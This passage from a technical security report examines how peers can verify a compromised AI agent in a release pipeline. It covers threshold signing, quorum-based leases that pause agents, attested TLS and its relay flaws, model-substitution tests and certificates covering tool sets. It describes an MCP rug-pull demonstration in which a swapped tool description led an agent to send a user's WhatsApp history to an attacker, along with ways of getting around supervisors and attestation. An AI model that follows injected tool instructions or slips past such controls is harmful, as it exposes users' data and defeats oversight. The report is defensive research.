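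The operator can store the key in a file, the operating system's keychain or a trusted execution environment. A trusted execution environment would make the key harder to copy even if the operating system were compromised. An attacker who controlled the system could probably still request signatures, since the service that screens requests would run on that system. Zou and colleagues haven't yet measured the design's performance or its security under realistic attacks.

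#### Putting the signer on another machine

D's operator could run the signer on a machine that the attacker doesn't control. The signer might sign at most 15 patches a day for D, and refuse changes to the build scripts and anything that looks like a review approval. The attacker could then get signatures only for requests that fit those rules, but a malicious change to an ordinary source file might still fit them. E would therefore know only that a request from D's host satisfied the rules.

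The signer also has to identify the agent that made each request. *HDP* (2026) describes a protocol for recording how a person's authority passes from one agent to another. In version 0.1, the issuer signs every step with its own key, so the signature shows that the issuer recorded the step, but not which agent took it. The planned version 0.2 adds keys for individual agents and signatures that require several parties.

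### Requiring more than one machine

A signature key can also be split so that D's host never has all of it. In Ed25519, the signature scheme that the mandatory MLS cipher suite uses, one part of a signature is a number of the form s = r + c × x. Here x comes from the private key, r is a secret number used once, and c depends on the message. Two machines can each compute part of this sum. In a toy version that keeps only remainders after division by 11, x is 7, and D's host holds 3 while a second machine holds 4. For one message, r is 5, split into 2 and 3, and c is 6:

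```
D's host:        2 + 6 × 3 = 20, remainder 9
second machine:  3 + 6 × 4 = 27, remainder 5
combined:        9 + 5     = 14, remainder 3
with whole key:  5 + 6 × 7 = 47, remainder 3
```

The resulting signature is the same as one made with the whole key, so E checks it like any other signature from D. Real protocols use very large numbers and add steps to stop a compromised machine from manipulating the random values. Threshold schemes extend this so that, for example, any three of five machines can sign together.

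The machines can also change their shares without changing D's public key. If D's host adds 2 and the second machine subtracts 2, the shares change from 3 and 4 to 5 and 2, which still add up to 7. An attacker who copied the 3 from D's host last month and steals the 2 from the second machine today can't combine them to get 7. Signature schemes that refresh shares like this are called proactive, and Canetti, Halevi and Herzberg (2000) gave a new formal definition of them.

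Splitting the key between D's host and a second machine stops an attacker on D's host from copying all of it. But if the second machine helps sign whatever D's host requests, the attacker can still get any signature they want. The second machine has to check requests against something the attacker doesn't control, such as the operator's policy or its own tests of the patch.

#### A quorum that grants short permissions

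*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) describes a system for AI agents that start large simulations on computing clusters. In this system, several machines must agree before a program may continue to act. The threat model includes an attacker who takes over the gateway, the host on which the agent runs. A filter on the gateway checks each job the agent tries to start, but Metere assumes the attacker can disable it.

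The other protections run elsewhere. A group of machines called coordinators keeps a shared record of which processes may act. Each process regularly sends a signed heartbeat and receives a lease, a short-lived permission. A supervisor program next to each process pauses it when its lease runs out. Hardware devices made by Metere's company, Enclawed, hold the signing keys.

With n coordinators, a decision needs q signatures:

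```
q = n − ⌊(n − 1)/3⌋
```

With four coordinators, a decision needs three signatures, so an attacker who controls one coordinator can't grant a lease alone. Two conflicting decisions would need six signatures from only four coordinators, so at least two must have signed both. Their conflicting signatures prove that they misbehaved, and the other coordinators can evict them.

Metere attacked the system while it ran a simulation with 16 processes. After he killed two of the four coordinators, all 16 processes paused within 3.23 seconds and resumed 1.32 seconds after the coordinators restarted. In another test, two coordinators used their real keys to sign conflicting decisions. The system evicted both, and the record didn't split. When two coordinators instead refused to approve honest decisions, the leases expired and all the work stopped. A group of two or three coordinators stops if one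 fails.

Supervision didn't measurably slow the simulation itself but added about 3 seconds to each job's start-up. All the coordinators and processes ran on a single physical machine, so the tests don't show how well the system works when an attacker has to break into separate hosts.

#### What root access still allows

Metere includes compromised cluster machines in the threat model but describes limits on what the system can do about them. An attacker with root access to such a machine, or with access to the job's user account, can stop the supervisor and let the process continue without a lease. The shared record will show that the lease has expired, and any program that checks the record can refuse the process's requests, but nothing pauses the process.

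The hardware device has the same weakness as D's security chip, in that any program running as the same user can ask it for a signature. Metere says the device makes this compromise visible rather than preventing it, because it helps maintain a signed log of its requests. A valid heartbeat therefore probably shows that the device is connected and hasn't detected tampering with itself, but not that the host's software is uncompromised.

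Metere excludes jobs that reach the cluster's scheduler other than through the agent's command tool. An attacker who controls the gateway and has the operator's scheduler credentials might start an unsupervised job this way.

While the operator controlled the gateway, the filter blocked all 24 forbidden jobs that agents attempted after receiving hostile instructions, and allowed all 108 legitimate ones. These tests used 16 agents running a small language model. But even in the most successful full run, only 5 of the 16 agents reported the simulated pressure to within 1% of the value in their own logs. Every wrong result came from a job that the policy allowed, and the system doesn't check results.

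#### Separate approvals for a release

The release team can require agreement between hosts without splitting a key. H could publish a package only if D has signed the patch, E has signed a review of it and F has signed the test results, with every signature covering the patch's hash. G would also have to show that it built the package from that patch. An attacker on D's host can supply only D's signature.

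This protects the release only if E and F do their own checks. If E approves patches because D reports that all tests pass, the attacker can get E's signature by sending that report as D. The hosts also need separate administrator passwords and access keys. If D's host stores a password for F's host, the attacker can take over both and sign for both agents.

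## Can remote attestation show that a host is sound?

The signing programs described so far give little protection once an attacker controls the operating system they run on. Remote attestation relies instead on D's hardware, which signs hashes of the software D has loaded. An IETF working group is adding attestation to the protocols that secure network connections. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel Protocols* (Mihalcea, 2026) sets out the goals.

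At best, attestation shows E that a genuine processor loaded approved software into a protected area. E also needs to know that this processor is in D's machine and that the software hasn't changed since it loaded.

### Attester, verifier and relying party

RFC 9334, the IETF's architecture for remote attestation, describes three roles. D's machine is the attester and produces evidence, a signed set of claims about what it has loaded. E is the relying party and has to decide whether to work with D. A verifier, often a separate service, appraises the evidence for E. A typical round goes like this:

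1. The verifier chooses a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and E sends it to D.
2. D's hardware combines the nonce with its measurements, which are the hashes it took as the software loaded. It signs the result with an attestation key that the manufacturer vouches for.
3. D sends this evidence to E, and E forwards it to the verifier.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with reference values, the known hashes of approved software.
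5. The verifier returns a signed result, and E applies its own policy to it.

RFC 9334 calls this the background-check model. In its passport model, D sends its evidence to the verifier in advance and then shows the signed result to anyone who asks. *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) lets D store such a result and reuse it for many connections until it is too old. This saves work, but a result obtained before a connection existed can't contain anything specific to that connection, so E has to trust that the key named in the result has stayed inside D's protected area.

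### What a trusted execution environment protects

The protected area, called a trusted execution environment, is often a whole virtual machine on servers, as with Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, and separate firmware or a separate protected program holds the attestation key. The host's operating system can still stop the virtual machine or cut its network connection, but by design it can't read or alter the memory.

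If D's harness, keys and network code all run inside such a virtual machine, an attacker who controls the rest of the host can't copy D's new keys as D creates them. This removes one of the three premises behind the conclusion that recovery is impossible while the attacker is present.

Agents weaken this protection because they run commands. If D runs its test commands in the same virtual machine that holds its keys, an attacker who gets a command line through D's tools is inside the protected area, and the processor protects the attacker's code along with D's. D's operator can reduce this risk by running the commands in a second virtual machine that has no keys.

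#### Why a loading-time hash ages

Suppose the processor measures D's software by hashing it when it loads at 9:00. At 9:20 an attacker exploits a bug in the harness and changes the running program in memory. At 9:30 E sends a fresh nonce. The hardware signs the 9:00 hashes together with the nonce, and every check succeeds. The nonce guarantees that the signature is new, but the hashes still describe the software as it was before the attack.

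One attestation protocol has this gap. According to its slides for an IETF meeting, complete freshness requires the trusted execution environment to measure the software again, which is outside the working group's scope. Some platforms let software add hashes of files that it opens later, but compromised software can stop adding them. A prompt injection doesn't change any program files, so D's measurements would remain correct while its model followed the attacker's instructions.

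### Evidence before, during or after the handshake

E also has to connect the evidence to the machine it is talking to. The IETF drafts do this for TLS, which begins each connection with a handshake. Suppose E connects to D, so that E is the client and D the server:

1. E sends a ClientHello with a random number and its half of a Diffie–Hellman exchange.
2. D answers with a ServerHello containing its own random number and half. Both agents can now compute a shared secret, from which they derive keys to encrypt the rest of the handshake.
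3. D sends its certificate, a signature over the messages so far, and a Finished message, which is a keyed checksum of the handshake.
4. Both agents derive the application keys from the shared secret and all the messages up to D's Finished message. These keys will encrypt D's patches. E completes the handshake with a Finished message of its own.

D's hardware can sign the evidence before, during or after this exchange. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) compares the three options. In a replay, the attacker reuses old evidence; in a relay, they present another machine's evidence as this one's; and in a diversion, they steer the client to a machine it didn't mean to reach.

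| When D's hardware signs | What has to change below the application | Attacks known in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | Certificate authorities or other trusted issuers | Replay and diversion |
| During the handshake | TLS itself | Diversion and relay |
| After the handshake | Nothing | None |

Signing the evidence before the handshake requires no change to TLS, but the evidence can't include anything from the connection, which doesn't exist yet. Signing during the handshake lets E judge D's machine by the time the connection opens. Sheffer and colleagues favour this option partly because it requires at most new settings in application code, which they consider more error-prone than shared TLS libraries, but Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet consider changes above TLS necessary for all three options.

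### Relay attacks on attested TLS

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet used ProVerif to examine evidence signed during the handshake. ProVerif searches formal models for attacks, much as Tamarin does. It assumes that encryption and signatures are perfect and that the attacker controls the network. In their model, the server attests itself, the client does not authenticate, and the two share no key beforehand. They started from a model in which they had already fixed the diversion attacks, so any remaining attack would be new.

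They chose AI agents as their example, covering traffic between agents and between an agent and its orchestrator, the program that coordinates it. Nothing in their model depends on how an AI model behaves, so the findings apply equally to an ordinary web service that attests itself in this way.

#### Seven ways to bind evidence

Trusted execution environments leave room in the evidence for a short value that the software supplies. The hardware signs this value with the measurements, so protocol designers use it to bind the evidence to a connection. The researchers tested seven choices and measured each against three levels of binding. Sardar (2026), in *Binding Properties for draft-fossati-seat-expat*, describes them as increasingly strong, so that each level implies the ones below it:

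- Level 1 ties the evidence to the Diffie–Hellman shared secret.
- Level 2 ties it to the client's handshake key, which depends on the complete ClientHello and ServerHello.
- Level 3 ties it to the client's application key, which depends on every message up to the server's Finished message.

Level 3 matters most to E because its key protects the data E sends after deciding to trust D. The table gives the results from the September version of the findings, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026). The early exporter is a value TLS can derive from the ClientHello alone.

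| Value that the hardware signs | Where the researchers found it | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS random number | Meta's private processing for AI | None |
| Separate attestation nonce from the client | No product named | None |
| Early exporter | No product named | 1 |
| Server's public key | No product named | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No product named | 1 |
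| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Contrast, Cocos AI and an industry prototype | None |
| Attestation nonce, early exporter and server's public key | An earlier IETF draft | 1 |

All seven permit relay attacks. The March announcement, *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026), reported that none of the combinations reached level 1, so the September results are slightly better for the designs that use the early exporter. The researchers also proposed a mechanism that changes the server's signature message and reaches level 2. They doubt that evidence signed during the handshake can reach level 3 without further assumptions.

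#### What E gets wrong

Suppose D's operator keeps an uncompromised spare machine that runs exactly the approved software. E connects to D's compromised host and asks for evidence. In the simplest relay, the attacker forwards E's nonce to the spare, which returns genuine evidence, and the attacker passes it to E.

The verifier correctly concludes that a genuine processor with approved software, in this case the spare, has just signed E's nonce. E wrongly assumes that this processor is at the other end of its connection. E then sends D confidential files, which the attacker reads, and gives extra weight to patches that the attacker has altered. The spare's operator sees only an ordinary request for evidence.

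Adding D's public key to the evidence stops this simple relay if the matching private key exists only on the machine that signs. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet point out that operators sometimes load the private key from outside when the machine starts, and that a bug can leak it. If the operator has put the same key on D's host and on the spare, the spare's evidence contains the key that E expects, and the attacker uses D's copy to complete the handshake. This is the cloned-agent problem again, but E now has hardware evidence that appears to confirm the clone is sound.

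Sardar argues that if attestation fails whenever the private key leaks, as ordinary TLS does, it adds little security and creates false confidence. He accepts that any binding to the public key assumes that the private key doesn't leak. His argument is weaker when D generates its key inside the protected area and never exports it, since the attacker then has to break that area first.

#### Affected products and vendors' responses

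CVE-2026-33697 is the entry for this flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It has a severity of 7.5 out of 10, rated high. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues list these affected implementations:

- Meta's private processing for AI
- Cocos AI
- Contrast, from Edgeless Systems
- a prototype that the Confidential Computing Consortium's attestation group had adopted
- two software libraries from Privasys

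The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's design without using formal methods and did not find the relay attacks, according to Sardar.

The researchers first reported the flaw to a vendor in October 2025. Cocos AI publicly acknowledged the attacks in February 2026 and published an advisory in March that rated them 7.8. The consortium's group declared its prototype vulnerable in July and archived it. A day later, the designers of the original IETF draft withdrew it. Edgeless Systems published an advisory, rated 7.4, at the end of July. In August, Cocos AI published two more advisories, both rated 9.1, about its attestation during the handshake. Privasys issued five advisories on 3 September and the next day switched both libraries to attestation after the handshake.

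Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues count eleven published entries, but several describe the same flaw in different databases or products. They compare the entries' scores with those of attacks on the hardware itself, which range from 2.5 to 5.9, and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest parts of confidential computing. The scores only partly support this conclusion, because the scoring system gives lower scores to attacks that need physical access or high privileges, and two of the listed hardware attacks have no score.

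### The revised design for evidence during the handshake

Sheffer and colleagues have replaced the withdrawn draft with a new way to bind evidence. In the August 2026 version, D computes the value for its hardware to sign as follows, slightly simplified:

```
base   = Expand(zeros, "attestation base", Hash(ClientHello ... ServerHello))
binder = Expand(base, "attestation", Hash(D's public key))
```

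E computes the same binder from the messages it sent and received, and rejects the evidence if the two binders differ. In the example with the spare, if the attacker replaces D's half of the Diffie–Hellman exchange with its own, the spare and E see different ServerHello messages, so the spare's evidence contains the wrong binder. If the attacker forwards both messages unchanged, the binder is right, but the attacker can't compute the connection's keys because it lacks the secret numbers behind those messages. The defence works only if the spare computes the binder from its own handshake.

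The binder contains no secret. Sheffer and colleagues argue that it doesn't need one, because each side contributes fresh random material, which makes every connection's binder unique. They claim this makes their design as resistant to relays as one that uses keys from the finished connection. They couldn't use such keys because D's hardware signs before the keys exist. They also rejected the early exporter because it includes nothing from the server and has no secret input unless the two sides already share a key.

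Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues disagree. They report that the August version fails to reach level 3 in their ProVerif model and in a separate proof on paper, and they consider it still vulnerable to CVE-2026-33697. Their informal explanation is that no shared secret goes directly into the binder. They add that some working group participants reproduced the result by changing one value in the published model.

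Part of the disagreement is about what counts as resistance to relays. Sheffer and colleagues take it to mean that nobody can use evidence from one connection in another. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues also want the evidence tied to the exact key that encrypts application data, so a design could meet the first definition but not theirs. Sardar has argued since July that even level 2 is insufficient, which would mean that his group's own proposed repair is also incomplete. Sheffer and colleagues acknowledge that their design still needs formal validation. Another participant, Ritz, has been analysing the new binder independently.

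#### When only the identity key is protected

Where D's TLS software runs may matter more to the release team. Sheffer and colleagues allow an arrangement in which the trusted execution environment holds D's private key but the TLS software runs in the ordinary operating system. An attacker on D's host can then carry out the handshake with E and obtain the signature and the evidence from the trusted execution environment. Both are genuine and come from D's machine, but the attacker still has the connection's keys and can read or change everything that passes.

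The draft requires the protected area to check that the binder matches the key it holds, so the attacker can't pass the evidence off under another machine's key. This check doesn't keep the attacker out of D's own connections. Sheffer and colleagues state that binding the key does not by itself secure TLS software that runs outside the protected area. They recommend measuring that software too, but a hash taken when the software loads won't reveal changes the attacker makes afterwards. D's operator therefore has to run both the TLS software and whatever reads the decrypted messages inside the protected area.

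### Evidence after the handshake

Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, wait until the connection exists. Four of the five authors of the in-handshake draft also worked on this alternative, so the two designs don't come from separate camps. It uses a TLS feature called an exporter, which lets software derive new secrets from a finished connection. E sends D a request that includes the verifier's nonce, and D computes:

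```
exported value = Exporter("Attestation", request, 32 bytes)
binder         = Hash(D's public key, exported value)
```

D's hardware signs the binder with its measurements, and D returns this evidence with a certificate and a new signature. The exported value depends on the shared secret and on the handshake up to D's Finished message. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues believe that this design can reach level 3 on its own. But the July version describes its formal analysis as unfinished, so the absence of known attacks may partly reflect how much each design has been studied.

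A secret in the binder doesn't stop every relay. If the attacker on D's host has completed the handshake with E, the attacker knows the exported value and can send the resulting binder to the spare. If the spare signs any value it receives, E gets matching evidence from the wrong machine. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues therefore require that only signed code can request evidence, and that the measurements include the TLS software that handles the exchange after the handshake. The platform has to provide these guarantees. The protocol alone, they write, shows only that the protected area knows D's identity key.

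#### The gap before the evidence arrives

With this design, E has a working encrypted connection to D before it knows anything about D's machine. According to the minutes in the IETF's *SEAT*, participant Paul Wouters doubted at the working group's November 2025 meeting that a formal analysis would cover how to stop an application from using such a connection too soon. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues now require the peers to complete attestation before they send any application data, and ban session resumption, a shortcut for reopening a recent connection, because it could bypass the check. An application that ignores these rules can still send data early, whereas a failed check during the handshake prevents the connection from opening.

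Waiting until after the handshake to send evidence helps protect D's privacy, because D can ask E to authenticate first. If a server sends evidence during the handshake, before the client has authenticated, anyone who connects can learn which software and firmware versions the server runs.

The IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, a list of the working group's documents, includes new September 2026 versions of both drafts. The design that attests after the handshake was at version 04, and the one that attests during it was at version 07. Both were still individual proposals, and the group had adopted only the document on goals and use cases.

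### Repeating the check

An agent's connection may stay open for days, but evidence describes at most the moment when the hardware produced it. With attestation after the handshake, E can send another request. The new request produces a new exported value, so D can't reuse its earlier evidence.

When attestation happens during the handshake, a server can't renew its evidence as simply. TLS lets a server ask a client to authenticate again, but doesn't yet let a client ask the same of a server. Sheffer and colleagues consider adding evidence to a proposed TLS message, either the one for renewing keys or the one for updating certificates. Until the working group decides, the agents can open a new connection with fresh evidence before closing the old one. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet cite this problem in arguing against attestation during the handshake. They argue that if agents need attestation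 after the handshake anyway, also doing it during the handshake adds complexity without a security benefit that they can identify. Agents that need only one check can make it immediately after the handshake.

Repeated attestation helps only if the hardware measures D's software again each time. If it does, and E asks for evidence every ten minutes, a lasting change to the measured files goes unnoticed for at most ten minutes, and for five on average. If the hardware keeps signing the hashes from 9:00, asking more often does not reveal later changes. An attacker who knows the schedule might also avoid detection by restoring the approved files shortly before each check.

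Repeated attestation is more useful for agents, but also harder. Participants in the November 2025 meeting proposed AI agents as a use case because the agents' trusted software can change quickly. D might legitimately install a new test tool between two checks, but the verifier would reject D until someone added the tool's hash to the reference values. D's operator could avoid this by approving many versions in advance, but then an attacker could install an old version with a known flaw and still pass.

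### What evidence would have to cover in a group session

The TLS drafts bind evidence to a connection between two machines. The release team's messages may pass through a delivery service or a routing node, where D's TLS connection ends. According to a draft on workload attestation submitted to the IETF, evidence tied to a TLS connection doesn't reach a program behind the point where that connection ends. If E received evidence from the delivery service's connection, it would learn about the delivery service's machine, not D's.

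For an MLS session, D's evidence would have to cover D's leaf keys, the session and the epoch. The following sketch adapts the design that attests after the handshake. It is an illustration, not part of the MLS standard, and has no security proof. MLS has an exporter too, which derives secrets from the current epoch:

```
exported value = MLS-Exporter("attestation", verifier's nonce, 32 bytes)
binder         = Hash(D's leaf node, exported value)
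```

The leaf node ties the evidence to D's keys, and the exported value ties it to one session, epoch and membership. D's protected area would compute the binder, have the hardware sign it together with the measurements, and send the evidence to the session. E would compute the binder from its own copy of the key tree and compare it with the one in D's evidence.

The leaf node is more important in this design than the public key is in TLS, because all eight agents know the exported value for an epoch, while only two parties know the one for a TLS connection. Without D's leaf node in the binder, B could present evidence about its own machine as evidence about D's. The platform would also have to show that D's private keys originated inside the protected area. Otherwise the attacker could load D's stolen keys and session state into a sound machine, get evidence there, and keep using the same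 keys on D's host.

#### Joining and changing epochs

D publishes its KeyPackages before it can identify the session it will join, so evidence inside a KeyPackage couldn't cover the session or the epoch. Evidence signed before a TLS handshake has the same weakness. A stronger rule would require D to join, compute the exported value and then send evidence covering that value. D could decrypt the session's messages as soon as it joined, so the others would have to hold back confidential files until they had checked the evidence.

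The exported value changes with every epoch, and requiring new evidence each time could take many appraisals. If each of the eight agents sends its evidence to the other seven and every recipient has it appraised separately, one round takes 56. A shared verifier whose signed results everyone accepts would reduce that to eight, but an attacker who took over the verifier could vouch for D's compromised host to the whole team.

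The team could reduce the overhead further by relying on D's signatures between checks, since these already cover the session and the epoch. If evidence shows that D's signature key can't leave the protected area, each later signature shows that the request for it came through that area, but not that the software inside is still sound. The team would therefore want new evidence when D joins, when D replaces its signature key, and at regular intervals.

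E would also have to insist that D's MLS software and harness run inside the protected area, because protecting only the signature key would achieve no more than a security chip does.

### When the protected area fails

All of these designs assume that the trusted execution environment works, but researchers have broken several such environments. Some attacks need physical access, for example to the connection between the processor and its memory. Others exploit flaws in firmware or in the way the processor isolates virtual machines, and an attacker who already controls the host's software may be able to use them remotely. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues list attacks on Intel and AMD systems, including TEE.fail, BadRAM and TDXdown.

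An attacker who can read the protected memory can copy D's keys while the evidence still describes the software accurately. Stealing an attestation key is worse, because the attacker can then sign any measurements with any nonce and any binder. E would receive evidence of approved software from a machine that might be running none of it, and better binding in TLS or MLS would not prevent this.

One broken processor could endanger agents on other machines. Suppose the attacker extracts the attestation key from a machine of their own and also has D's identity key. If E accepts any genuine processor of the right type, the attacker can pose as D from that machine. E could accept only D's particular chip, recognized by its identifier, but participants in the IETF discussion have asked how a relying party would learn the correct identifiers. Cloud providers may also move D to different hardware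 without warning.

Sheffer and colleagues recommend using attestation together with ordinary certificates, because an undisclosed flaw in one class of hardware could let many machines produce false evidence. An attacker would then need D's certified key as well as a broken processor. Manufacturers can repair some flaws with new firmware, and a verifier can reject machines that still run the old version. But this works only for disclosed flaws, and a firmware update can't undo the theft of a key that verifiers still accept.

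## What can peers verify when an agent's weights or tools change?

Someone can alter D's weights or tools without changing its keys, which leaves its credential valid. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a proposal for governing machine identities, points out that an agent can present a correctly issued SPIFFE certificate while running a compromised model. E therefore needs a separate check that fails when the model or tools change.

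### Weights in a file and weights in memory

If D's operator runs the model on D's own host, D's harness can check the weight files before loading them. The publisher hashes each file and signs the list of hashes, and the harness hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed list. This catches files that someone altered on a download server or on D's disk, but not a dormant payload that was already in the weights when the publisher signed the list. An attacker who controls D's host can also skip the check and report that it succeeded.

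E can rely on the result more if D's hardware measures the weights as they load and signs the measurement. *EAT-AI-Agents* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, describes a company's agent that must attest its model's hash before using a protected service. The draft leaves prompts and tools as possible later additions. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) reports a small trial in which a software-emulated TPM signed state that included the model version. The recorded version was only a label, not the hash of a real model file. The trial therefore shows that the message formats work but provides little evidence about real hardware.

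Like other hashes taken at loading, these don't reveal later changes. An attacker who controls the host may be able to overwrite some of the weights in memory or load an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour without altering the main file. To prevent both, a trusted execution environment has to include the graphics chip if the model runs there, and its harness has to reject adapters the operator hasn't approved.

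#### PTV: an identity tied to a model and a policy

Damodaran (2026), in *The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity*, proposes to make the model part of what an agent proves about itself. The operator first enrols D with an approved model and policy. When E later asks for proof, it sends a nonce, and D answers with one of two things:

- hardware evidence, which the verifier reads directly
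- a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it

The draft's example of such a statement is that the hash of D's configuration matches an enrolled value. A hospital could then confirm that an approved model was in place without seeing the weights or any patient records. In a prototype, making a proof took about 187 milliseconds and checking it took less than 5 milliseconds.

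Damodaran describes the proof as showing that an approved model carried out a task correctly. A matching configuration hash shows less, because the attacker could leave the approved configuration in place and send output from another model. The draft acknowledges that its method doesn't detect weights replaced or fine-tuned after enrolment, or an agent manipulated by prompt injection. It describes a valid attestation as a false signal if the agent's behaviour has drifted. It recommends requesting new evidence for each risky decision, which helps only if the hardware measures the weights again. This version of the draft was due to expire in October 2026.

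### Models that another company serves

If D's model runs on a provider's servers, neither D's operator nor E can hash the weights. The provider could attest its own machines, but *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) notes that most hosted model services lack the hardware for this. The provider could instead produce a cryptographic proof that a particular program computed each answer. According to Zhou, one such system, BAID, takes about 120 seconds per proof for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is far too slow for an agent that calls its model hundreds of times.

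That leaves tests on the model's output. Researchers designed most of them to catch providers who charge for one model and secretly use a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains why such substitutions are hard to detect. A provider can run the same model with less precise numbers (quantisation), send only some requests to the substitute, or recognise test questions and answer those with the real model.

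*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test that compares an LLM API with a local copy of the advertised model. The local copy answers each prompt many times, and the tester finds where the API's single answer ranks among the local ones. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so an uneven spread of ranks across prompts suggests a different model. The prompts resemble ordinary traffic, which makes the test harder for a provider to recognise.

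#### Surprising answers as evidence of another model

Honest providers also change the output. They choose their own temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, and may add penalties for repetition or a default system prompt. A strict test would accuse many of them. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to discount these effects before looking for a substitute. The tester has a copy of the advertised model and uses it to work out how surprising each answer is:

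```
score = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation
```

The surprise of a token (a word or piece of a word) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the advertised model gave it. Suppose a typical answer to some prompt has a total surprise of 120, with a standard deviation of 10. An answer with a total of 155 scores 3.5, because it is 3.5 standard deviations above the typical total. The tester then picks the single temperature that best centers the whole batch's scores on zero, which corrects for most of the effect of an honest provider's settings. The tester counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares that count with a limit set by running the real model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

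The test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest services. The table shows how often the test caught a provider that sent 10% of 200 requests to a substitute.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers, fixed settings | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
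| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper sibling | 89% | 100% |

Under the same conditions, an adapted version of the 2025 rank test caught none of the substitutions it was tested on, although the adaptation was *API-TAIL*'s own. One audit costs less than 16 cents in service charges and takes a few minutes on a GPU.

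The failure in the fourth row is serious for D. With ordinary requests, the test almost never detected the previous release, and even at a substitution rate of 25% it caught only 7%. A model that an attacker has fine-tuned slightly may be closer to the original than an earlier release is. If it misbehaves only in response to a trigger, ordinary prompts would probably reveal nothing. The test also accepts some changes in numerical precision, because its legitimate configurations include them. It needs the advertised weights, so nobody outside the company can use it on a closed model.

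D's operator can run such a test, but E would struggle to run it through D. E sees patches, not the exact prompts and answers behind them. If E sent D test prompts, an attacker on D's host could forward them to the genuine model and use a different model for the real work.

### Tools that change after approval

Agents often get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an agent list a server's tools, read their descriptions and call them. A person usually approves the tools when the agent first connects. The server can send a different description later, and the model reads the new text as part of its instructions. Security researchers call this kind of change a rug pull.

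In 2025, the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack using a server that first offered a harmless tool for returning a fact of the day. After the user had approved the tool, the server replaced its description with instructions that made the agent send the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker. The agent sent the history through a separate, legitimate WhatsApp tool, so a check on that tool would have found nothing wrong.

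A tool can also change while its description stays the same. If D's test runner is a program on D's host, someone can replace the file. If it is a remote service, its owner can change the code without sending D anything new. Zhou cites ETDI, an extension to MCP that signs tool descriptions and gives each version a fixed definition. This makes changes to a description detectable, but a remote service's signed description doesn't show what code the service runs.

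### A certificate that covers the tool set

Zhou's answer is to put the tools into the agent's certificate. Each tool contributes its name, version, permissions and a hash. The issuer puts these entries into a standard order and format, hashes the whole list, and signs a certificate that contains the result:

```
certified hash = SHA-256(list of approved tools)
current hash   = SHA-256(list of tools D has now)
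```

When D asks to use a protected resource, a verifier checks that D's certificate leads back to a trusted root through valid signatures, that the current hash matches the certified one, that the resource is within D's level of trust, and that nobody has revoked the certificate. If D has gained a web browser since the issuer signed the certificate, the hashes differ and the verifier refuses the request. The hash doesn't cover D's memories or conversations, so ordinary work doesn't change it. Hashing ten tools takes about 5 microseconds.

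For open-source tools, the entry includes a hash of the source code. For closed tools, Zhou can hash only the public description: the name, version and request format. The owner of a closed tool can therefore change how it works without changing the certificate's hash. The certificate identifies the model only by provider, name and version, with no hash of the weights.

The verifier also needs an accurate list of D's current tools. If D's harness supplies the list, an attacker on D's host can submit the approved list while D uses other tools. A list from a separate proxy that carries every tool call is harder to fake, at least for tools that D can reach only through the proxy. D is also allowed to run commands, a kind of tool Zhou calls unbounded. The certificate correctly records that D can run code, but an attacker can use that permission to do almost anything they would want a new tool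 for.

#### Replaying the model's work

Zhou checks the model by having a verifier rerun it. A log holds a hash of each message, signed by both its sender and receiver, so a compromised D can't later claim that it received a different request from an honest B. The verifier obtains the original request, runs the declared model on it with the same settings, and compares the new output with what D sent. The main measure, CharMatch, is the share of character positions at which the two texts agree.

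Checking a model by repeating a prompt works only if the model gives nearly the same answer each time. Zhou tested nine models from seven providers, using 100 prompts with the temperature set to zero. Repeated answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed at 98.7% of positions, but those from Kimi K2.5 agreed at only 16.9%. On average, two answers from the same model agreed at 53.8% of positions, and answers from different models agreed at 11.4%.

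The averages are far apart, but individual answers overlap a great deal. At the best threshold, the share of same-model pairs that fail and the share of different-model pairs that pass add up to about 43% for a single comparison (Youden's J = 0.572). Zhou's security argument assumes that a substitute passes at most 2% of the time. If that holds at this threshold, about 41% of honest answers would fail. Zhou notes that code is especially difficult, because two runs tend to produce either almost identical or quite different text.

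More comparisons help. If a model passes n tests on randomly chosen prompts, then with 99% confidence the share of prompts on which it would fail is at most:

```
1 − 0.01^(1/n)
```

The bound is about 9% after 50 tests and 2.3% after 200. At 2.3%, if D handles 1,000 prompts like the tested ones, 23 of its answers could still differ, and one of them could be the malicious patch. The bound does not cover a trigger that is absent from the test prompts.

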